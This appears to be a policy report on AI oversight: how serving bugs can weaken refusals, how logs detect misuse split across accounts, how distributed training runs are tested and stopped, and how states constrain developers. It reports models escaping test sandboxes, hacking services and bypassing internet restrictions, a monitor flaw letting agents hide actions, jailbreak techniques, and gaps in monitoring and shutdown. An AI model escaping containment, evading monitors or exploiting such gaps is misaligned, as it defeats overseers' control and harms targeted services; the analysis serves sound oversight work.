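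Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected the increase with a routine change that day in how the router spread requests across servers.

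The compiler bug shows how hard such a fault can be to reproduce. Claude's software calculates the probability of each possible next token at 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some of these operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August it rewrote the code to fix the precision and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

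Anthropic's account covers the quality of answers and mentions no failed refusals or failed classifiers, but refusals depend on the same token probabilities as everything else the model writes. As an invented example, suppose that after a dangerous request the model begins a refusal with "I" 90% of the time and with "Sorry" 6% of the time, and begins a helpful answer with "Sure" the other 4%. If a fault removes the most likely token, the chance of "Sure" rises to 40%. The model might still refuse a few words later, and a classifier might catch the answer, but the trained refusal would be much weaker on that hardware than on any other.

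Safety tests on a single platform are therefore weak evidence about the others. The second and third faults never occurred on Bedrock or Google Cloud, so no test there could have found them. Even the routing fault would have been easy to miss. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a tester who sends 100 independent prompts has about a 55% chance of reaching one of those servers. At Bedrock's peak rate, the chance is about 16%. At the highest rate possible on Google Cloud, the tester would need about 750,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Even a tester who reached one of those servers might not notice anything wrong with its answer.

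Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Safety tests also need to run continuously on every combination of chip and platform, including after updates to the software or the model. Testing the weights once before release does not detect a fault that the serving software introduces later.

### Misuse that appears only in combined logs

A classifier that checks one request at a time can't detect misuse spread over many requests, each of which looks harmless or fails by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also span many requests.

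Suppose a monitoring program raises an alarm after 100 nearly identical prompts in a day. A group sends 300 such prompts in one day through 10 accounts, spread evenly over five regions. Each account sends 30 and each region's log contains 60, so the program raises no alarm unless somebody combines the logs.

Anthropic therefore requires all prompts to Fable 5 and all its replies to be stored for 30 days, on every platform. The rule took effect when the model came out on 9 June 2026, and by November it also covered Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It mainly affects businesses that had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. Automated systems examine the stored text. Anthropic's staff can read a conversation only through a controlled procedure, for instance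 after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The text is deleted after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires it to be kept.

Anthropic describes its policies for these models as following the model to every platform, but different companies hold and examine the data.

| Service | Who sets rate limits | Where the stored Fable 5 data are | Who examines them |
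|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | With Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | With Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Bedrock | AWS | With AWS, in the region that processed the request | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | With Google, in the customer's chosen region or group of regions | Google and Anthropic |

The rate-limit entries for the cloud services come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Microsoft's Foundry is closer to Anthropic's own service, since Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* says Anthropic operates the model and processes the data.

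The cloud services also have the blocking classifiers. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists classifiers for cybersecurity and life sciences on Bedrock. Since AWS processes the requests and does not pass their content to Anthropic, the classifiers presumably run on AWS's side, even if Anthropic supplies them. Google Cloud states that both Google and the model's developer use automated tools, including classifiers, to search the data stored on its service. Google also requires customers to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stay in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools run inside that cloud.

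Amazon's arrangement used to be more like Google's. When Fable 5 came out, Bedrock customers had to accept a setting under which AWS could share their prompts and replies with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. By November, AWS had replaced the setting with one that allows only its own staff to review the data, and it now states that it shares no content with model developers.

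This change protects customers' privacy but leaves a gap in monitoring. If a group has one account with Anthropic and another with AWS, each company has only part of the evidence. AWS can suspend the account it has caught, but that doesn't put the group on Anthropic's ban list unless the two companies share their findings.

Residency rules can split the evidence further. When a request runs in another region, AWS stores the text there, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A customer in the UAE that uses global routing could therefore have prompts stored on several continents for up to 30 days, even if its ordinary logs stay in the UAE. If the customer restricts processing to one country to prevent this, the stored text stays in that country too. The guide does not specify whether AWS's detection software compares regions.

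A provider could store less data and still detect some patterns. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, whereas it keeps everything for Fable 5. Storing only flagged traffic is much better for privacy, but it can't reveal a campaign whose individual requests all look innocent. Google stores logs in the customer's own environment for a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model that permits more cybersecurity work, and analyses anonymised "shingles". Shingles are usually short overlapping fragments of text, and two prompts that share most of them are probably near-copies. Comparing them should work well against an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of one prompt, but less well against one who divides a project into very different tasks.

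### Leaving the logs with the customer

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule. Some hold legal or medical material that only certain people may read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, due in phases from autumn 2026. It lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of the traffic, but they send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text.

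The plan suits one of the threats Anthropic describes, the theft of a company's login details, because the company has a strong reason to act on the warning. It is much less effective if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic could still block requests with its real-time classifiers, which apply to all traffic. In the announcement, Anthropic also promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but doesn't specify whether that includes the accounts of different customers. If it doesn't, and someone uses stolen logins from two banks, each bank's storage will hold only part of the pattern of misuse.

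Eligible customers can use Fable without data retention until the new system is ready. AWS planned to end this exception on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Until then, classifiers check those customers' requests as they arrive, but there is no 30-day record to search for slower campaigns.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* explains that its existing systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, while the new one is meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting staff read them. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but no prompts or replies. OpenAI would learn of a customer's misuse even if the customer preferred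 to hide it. But its staff could not read the conversation to check for a false alarm, so they would have to rely on the signal or ask the customer.

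## Testing and stopping a run spread over several sites

The weights in a distributed run differ from step to step and often from site to site, so anyone testing the model during the run has to pick a version of it. Stopping the run also requires a decision about what exactly should stop.

### Which model a test examines

In lockstep training, all replicas are the same after each step, apart from rounding, so test results for one apply to all. A DiLoCo run with eight sites has eight different replicas between exchanges, and merging them produces a ninth model.

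In Decoupled DiLoCo, where the syncer merges the sites' work in the background, the replicas never fully match. Google divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one at each step. At any moment, a site therefore has one fragment that it has just received and another that it has been changing by itself for more than 20 steps. The syncer's official version also combines fragments merged at different steps. The syncer has no AI chips, so a tester first has to copy that version to machines that do.

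The official version is still the sensible default to test, since it is the one the developer will keep. It is probably also the more capable one. Google tried letting each site blend the incoming fragment with its own, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that overwriting the site's fragment worked better when there were many sites.

However, a test of the merged model can miss something that only one replica has learned. Suppose only one of eight sites trains on virology texts. Plain averaging shrinks that site's changes to an eighth of their size, so for a while its replica may answer questions about viruses better than the merged model does. The replicas can also be far from the merged model, because the changes from different sites are almost at right angles to one another. If eight such changes are equally large, each replica is about 94% as far from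 the merged model as from the weights it started with (√(7/8) ≈ 0.94). Distance between weights is only a rough guide to behaviour, but a test of the merged model cannot be assumed to cover the replicas.

For a connected site, the difference is probably harmless, because about two dozen steps change little in a million-step run. A site that has lost its link is a bigger concern. At 10 seconds per step, it takes 8,640 steps a day on its own data, and testing the official version doesn't show how those steps have changed the site's copy.

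In asynchronous reinforcement learning, remote sites run slightly old versions of the model. These barely differ from the newest version, but they take the actions, sometimes with tools that can run code. Testing the newest weights at headquarters therefore doesn't replace monitoring what the model does at each site.

### Saving the whole run at one moment

To test every replica, an auditor needs a checkpoint of the whole run. This is harder than copying each site's weights, because some messages are always in transit. Suppose a site sends finished work to the syncer. If the developer saves the site's state just before it sends the work and the syncer's state just after the work arrives, a restored run will repeat the work and count the same text twice. If the developer instead saves the site's state after it sends the work and the syncer's state before the work arrives, neither saved state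 includes the work, and the restored run loses it.

Google's system avoids this with an algorithm that the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985. One program saves its state and sends a marker to the others. Each program that receives the marker saves its state before handling any later message, then sends out its own markers. It records the messages that arrive from each other program until that program's marker arrives, because those messages were in transit when the snapshot began. The method requires connections that deliver messages in the order they were sent, so that the marker separates messages sent before the snapshot from those sent after it.

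Training can continue during the snapshot. The snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same instant, but it is consistent, meaning that it records a message as received only if it also records it as sent. The developer can resume the run from it.

A global snapshot takes up far more storage than the official weights. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, the official weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. To resume training, each site also needs the running averages that its optimiser keeps. At three 32-bit numbers per weight, the snapshot takes up 12 terabytes per site, or 96 terabytes for eight sites. A developer could still save snapshots this large, but probably not after every step.

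An inspector from a host state may have access to only one site. The inspector can test a complete and nearly current replica there, but cannot compare it with the replicas at other sites or with the official version.

### Replaying a run

A snapshot records the state of the replicas but not the steps that led to it. An auditor cannot reliably recover those steps by repeating a Decoupled DiLoCo run, because chance affects which sites report in time for each merge. Google's 5-billion-weight Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on school mathematics after training without simulated failures and 28.7 after training with them, though some of that gap may be noise.

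Google has each program in a run keep a vector clock, a list of its own step and the latest step it knows of for every other program. The program attaches this list to every message it sends. A log of these lists might show, for instance, that the official update at step 500 included one site's work up to step 499 and nothing from another. Google can use the log to replay the run deterministically, with the same events in the same order and the same resulting weights.

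Google's stated reasons are reliability and debugging, but the same tools would suit an outside audit.

| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The official weights at one moment | How that version behaves in tests | How the sites' own replicas behave |
| A global snapshot | How every replica behaves, and whether one has drifted | What happened between snapshots |
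| Two snapshots, the log between them, the training data and the software | Whether the recorded events really lead from one snapshot to the next, and how any replica behaved in between | Whether somebody trained a separate copy and never merged it |

Replaying a whole frontier run would take as much computing as the original, so an auditor would have to replay a sample of it. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 snapshots, and the records are false for 50 of the intervals between them. An auditor who replays 60 intervals at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one with false records. For a 100-day run, those replays would still take six days on the entire cluster. Replaying a single site's share takes less computing but checks only that site.

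The auditor would also need the same type of chip and the same software as the developer, because rounding differences alone can change the result. Even a perfect match shows only that the official model came from the recorded events. If the operator of one site copied the weights and trained the copy for some other purpose, the official run would not change, so the replay would still succeed.

### Four ways to stop a run

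Stopping a distributed run can mean removing one site, halting synchronisation, ending all computation or making the weights unusable. These actions have very different effects, and different parties can carry them out. The table assumes a run like Decoupled DiLoCo, with a complete replica in each of several countries.

| Act | Host of one site | Host of the syncer | Cloud operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
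| Removing one site | Yes, its own | Yes, by blocking the site's messages to the syncer | Yes, if it runs the site | Yes |
| Halting synchronisation | Only for its own site | Yes, until the developer starts another syncer | Yes, if it runs the syncer | Yes |
| Ending all computation | No | No | Only if it runs every site | Yes, if every site receives the order and obeys |
| Making the weights unusable | No, only the copies on its territory | No, only the copies on its territory | No, only the copies on its machines | Only the copies it still controls |

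Halting synchronisation does not by itself end a run. The sites never wait for the syncer, so when it disappears they keep training and their replicas drift apart. In Google's published algorithm, a site's program ends when the global step count reaches its target. Only the syncer updates that count, so without it the program never ends. A government that shut down only the syncer could therefore turn one run into eight slower ones. A real system has other controls. Google's sites get their chips through a resource manager called Pathways, and a developer would presumably end all computation there.

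A single cloud operator may be able to stop a whole run without the developer's involvement. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters that all belonged to Microsoft, so Microsoft could have switched them all off.

Making the weights unusable is much harder than ending the computation. A run across eight sites has at least eight replicas of the weights, plus the official version and any saved checkpoints. Google's system also copies each replica into the ordinary memory of the site's machines after every step. A developer that encrypts its checkpoints can destroy the key instead of finding every file, but an unencrypted copy that somebody else has taken would still be usable. Ending training early does not make the weights worthless either, because a model that has seen 80% of its text may already be nearly as capable as the finished one.

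A host country's ability to stop a run depends partly on how the developer divides the model. If a pipeline splits the layers between two countries, either one can halt the run by closing its site. If that country also holds the only copies of its layers, the other country's layers are useless.

### The conflict between fault tolerance and shutdown

Developers want distributed runs to keep going when something breaks, but a government may want to be able to stop them. The argument that these aims conflict has two premises and a conclusion:

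1. A fault-tolerant run survives the loss of a site.
2. A state that closes the site on its territory causes such a loss.
3. Closing the site therefore slows the run but does not end it.

Google's experiments give limited support to the claim about survival. Its high uptime figures come from simulated failures in which individual chips break at random and later come back, whereas a government might close an entire site for good. The tests with borrowed chips are closer to that case, because Google repeatedly went from sixteen learners back to four. The average text score was 60.7, against 60.6 for a run that stayed at four. But the model in those tests had only 2 billion weights, and Google had planned the learners' departures. An unplanned closure could also take away the site's share of the training data, unless the developer has another copy.

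Some lockstep systems stop completely when they lose a site. Others can drop the site and continue, but a run with its pipeline split between countries would have to rebuild the missing layers elsewhere from a checkpoint.

A run that survives the closure of a site can still slow down a lot. If eight equal sites have 60 days of training left and one closes, the other seven need about 69 days. If the closed site had half of the computing power, the rest would need 120 days. A host with most of the chips can therefore come close to stopping the run by withdrawing them.

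The syncer treats a site that loses power because of a government order the same way as one that loses power in a storm. The site stops reporting, and the syncer gives its work a weight of zero. A government can also order the developer to end the run everywhere. Fault tolerance does not protect the run against that order, because the software only makes up for missing machines, and the run still depends on the developer's decision to continue.

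The central coordinator, or syncer, is another weakness in the argument. Google's system can keep running if it loses some learners, but it can't merge their work without the syncer. The state that hosts the syncer can therefore interrupt merging for the whole run, which no other state can do unless it hosts most of the sites. A determined developer could start a new syncer elsewhere from the last saved weights, without needing AI chips for it, so the interruption might last only hours.

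The conclusion holds when a host state acts alone against a developer that wants to continue, but not when the developer is willing to stop or a government can force it to. Fault tolerance also makes a local order easier to obey, because the developer can give up one site without losing the run. Whether this is good depends on whether each host should have a veto. If a run across eight countries could not continue without every site, any of the eight governments could halt training, even for bad reasons.

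A developer willing to stop a run may still be unable to stop every site. If the link to a site is down, the site won't receive the order to stop, and because it is fault-tolerant, it will keep training. Leases could help, as they do with safeguards. Suppose each site may train for an hour after its last renewal. A 10-minute network failure then doesn't interrupt training, but a site that stays cut off stops after 360 steps of 10 seconds each. The developer loses only the ability to keep training through long failures. The lease works only if the site obeys the deadline. Several states could share the keys for renewal, so that no single party could extend the run.

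### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a developer can halt by its own decision. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked each workload before letting it resume.

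The pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered only some of its work. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and many workloads for its upcoming model Astra were still on hold at the time of the announcement. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so OpenAI evidently had detailed control over which jobs ran.

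OpenAI's classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

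On 20 September, a model in a training run got around its internet restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) adds that this failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came roughly two hours late.

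OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had improved its shutdown systems first. The 11 days count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. Condon dates the wider decision to pause to 25 September or shortly afterwards, so most of the other work may have been paused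 for only about six days.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

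The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop a great deal of training for days or weeks when it wants to. They are weaker evidence about distributed runs, because OpenAI has not published where the paused work took place. The September failure is still a warning for distributed runs, because the automatic stop failed inside one company with a working alarm and staff on duty, and a run across several countries would have more links and operators that could fail. OpenAI also ended computation without making any weights unusable. It abandoned the model from the September incident and planned a fresh run, but deciding not to continue training a model does not delete it.

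### Runs without a coordinator

OpenAI's pauses all depended on a company that could order them. Kryś and colleagues argue that a truly decentralised run might have nobody who could give that order. They start from the view that society should be able to shut down AI models that are misaligned or misused. Even when a model's weights are public, the need for large data centres gives governments some control, but a peer-to-peer network could remove that control over both training and serving.

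New participants can join such a network without approval. Participants check each other's work with cryptographic proofs and synchronise directly with one another instead of through a syncer. When a machine drops out, the network reorganises itself, and a replacement can get its instructions from the remaining machines. Shutting down any one participant would therefore achieve very little, and the run would have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Kryś and colleagues add that the problem is worse for models that act as agents. Developers of decentralised AI have discussed the lack of an off-switch but have not found a clear solution.

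The argument describes a goal more than an existing system. The decentralised runs of the time still had some central coordination, and whoever provided it could withdraw it.

Governments could still act against a run with no single stopping point, because every participant's machine is in some country and a government could shut down the machines within its reach. If half of the computing power were in one country, shutting it down would double the remaining training time, just as in a distributed run. Shutting down the machines would be slow if there were thousands of small participants, but much easier if a few data centres supplied most of the chips.

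Scale also limits decentralised projects. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep leading, partly because they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent, and partly because the most advanced chips are too expensive for most other people. Very fast memory alone often accounts for nearly half of their cost. Kryś and colleagues also accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society has good enough defences against them. For the most capable models, the off-switch problem is therefore mainly a future one. The runs that matter most today still have a developer, and the practical difficulty is whether a government can make that developer stop.

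## Which state can reach which part of the system

In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had withdrawn two models from customers everywhere. The letter worked so quickly because Anthropic is an American company and American companies also run the clouds that resell its models. Other states also have some power over such a system, but over different people and machines.

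| | Legal levers | Physical levers | Whom it can give orders to | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Export licences, court orders, bans on government business | Access to the developer's offices and domestic sites | The developer and its staff | Other countries' models, and copies held abroad by people who ignore its orders |
| Host state | Permits, data laws, seizure | Police at the site, the power supply | The site's owner, operator and local staff | Replicas in other countries |
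| Market state | Conditions of sale, fines | Few, apart from blocking internet traffic | Any company that offers the model there | Training abroad, and models that nobody offers there |

One state often has several of these roles. The United States is Anthropic's home state, a large market for its models and home to the three big cloud companies that offer them. The June case therefore shows what a home state can do when conditions are very favourable to it.

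### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. Giving a foreign person access counted as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

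Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department privately informs one company that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

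Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

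The immediate cause of the export control was Amazon's discovery of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the administration's account and Anthropic's. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

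Anthropic disputed almost all of this the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

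Anthropic then tested the claim about other models. It reported on 30 June that Amazon's technique had produced one working demonstration of an attack, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious this bypass was, although much of it comes from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when pressed, he pointed to the department's AI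 testing centre, CAISI, as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the order arrived.

None of this rules out a more serious finding that the government kept secret. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so officials had reason to take any bypass of it seriously.

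### Why blocking countries was not enough

Providers can already keep requests inside a region or refuse requests from certain countries, but the order also depended on the user's nationality. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A filter that accepts only requests from the United States therefore misclassifies several kinds of user.

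| User | Did the order bar this person? | What a US-only filter does |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | No | Allows access |
| French citizen in Ohio on a work visa | Yes | Allows access, wrongly |
| French citizen in Ohio with permanent residence | No | Allows access |
| American in Paris | Unclear, because the order also covered sending the models abroad | Blocks access |
| French citizen in Paris | Yes | Blocks access |

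Suppose 10 million people in the United States use a model and 3% of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence. If the developer blocked every request from abroad, it would still be serving 300,000 people whom the order barred. Moving all the replicas to Texas would not help, because those people would still receive answers.

Business customers make the problem harder because a company usually connects its software to the model through one account, and the provider cannot see which employee is behind a request. According to an article in the National Law Review, the model may be built into sales tools, programming software or agents that send requests automatically. A foreign employee could use a controlled model without knowing it.

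Anthropic could in principle have asked users for passports, but the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, calls nationality a poor test of danger. The order applied to a French engineer defending a hospital but not to an American cybercriminal. Christakis thinks the government used this test because export control, which applies to foreigners, was the strongest tool it could use immediately. According to press reports, officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users within about 90 minutes.

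The US government had no obvious legal way to order a shutdown for Americans. Christakis goes through the alternatives:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.
- The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production and put its own orders first. It is a poor fit for recalling a product.
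- The United States has no agency that can recall AI software as a drug regulator can recall a medicine.

He compares the result with encryption in the 1990s, when the US restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home. So the American government had a stronger legal claim over a Canadian's use of Fable 5 than over an American's. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American and Canadian users apart.

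The first relaxation of the order avoided this problem. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of named organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. A provider can apply a list of organisations fairly easily because each one has an account, whereas a nationality rule would require it to check every user's papers.

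### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself. But customers who query a served model never receive its weights. A rule limited to the weights would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair the safeguards.

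Export controls might also apply to the models' outputs. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help somebody make.

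Treating remote access as an export is the broadest reading of US export control law and the hardest to defend. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

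The government could reply that access can amount to a slow transfer of the model through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the US covers source code and exempts the runnable version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to a chatbot a controlled release when it doesn't make the release of runnable software one.

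No court decided the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

If a developer serves Abu Dhabi from Virginia, the US government can apply export law only by relying on the disputed theory that access is an export. If the developer copies the weights to a site in Abu Dhabi, it sends abroad the part of the system that best fits export law. A replica in another country therefore puts the model within the host state's physical reach and also strengthens the home state's legal claim.

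### How the government used its power afterwards

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. This created a continuing arrangement that extended beyond the two models covered by the original order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

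It probably influenced other developers as well. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary testing scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Once a home state has used such a power, it may not need to use it often, even if a court would strike the power down.

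American courts can restrain the government, but usually not before its orders take effect. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk. It told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August that these actions violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the record supporting the government's actions "slim". The export order ended after 18 days, before any judge could examine it.

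The order also had no effect on foreign developers. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lutnick could cut off a French hospital's access to Fable 5, but he had no comparable power over Moonshot.

### The European Union as a market state

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. A training run spread over Texas, Norway and Abu Dhabi creates the same duties as one in a single building in Paris. The developer has to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. For the most capable models, it also has to test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. A developer from outside the EU normally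 has to appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to the model for its own evaluation. It can then ask the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model from the EU market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

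These powers depend on a company doing business in Europe, so a developer can escape most of them by leaving. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600 million but would lose €4 billion a year in revenue if it left. A profitable developer would therefore rather comply, or even pay the fine, than leave. A small laboratory with few European customers could block those customers.

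Whether the Act applies depends on where a company offers its model, so it matters little where the chips are. A replica in Texas that serves customers in Paris is part of a service covered by the Act. A replica in Frankfurt might not be covered if it served only customers in Brazil and the developer offered the model to nobody in the EU, though Germany could still act against the site because it is on German territory. Blocking by location also works much better here than it did for the American order. A developer told to leave the EU market can refuse European accounts and internet addresses, which will miss only people who disguise their location.

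The Commission has much less power over a model before its developer offers it to anyone in Europe. It cannot use the Act to halt a training run in Ohio, and the Act generally does not cover a model that a foreign developer uses only for its own research. An unreleased model can still be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

A market state also has trouble keeping a model available. When Fable 5 disappeared, a Commission spokesperson said the episode showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and several French politicians complained that America could switch off Europe's technology. The Commission could not restore access, because the AI Act lets it remove a model from sale but not compel a developer to sell one. Christakis argues convincingly that the order was not aimed at Europe, because Americans lost access too and officials seemed content with that, but a European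 hospital that had relied on the model lost it regardless of the motive.

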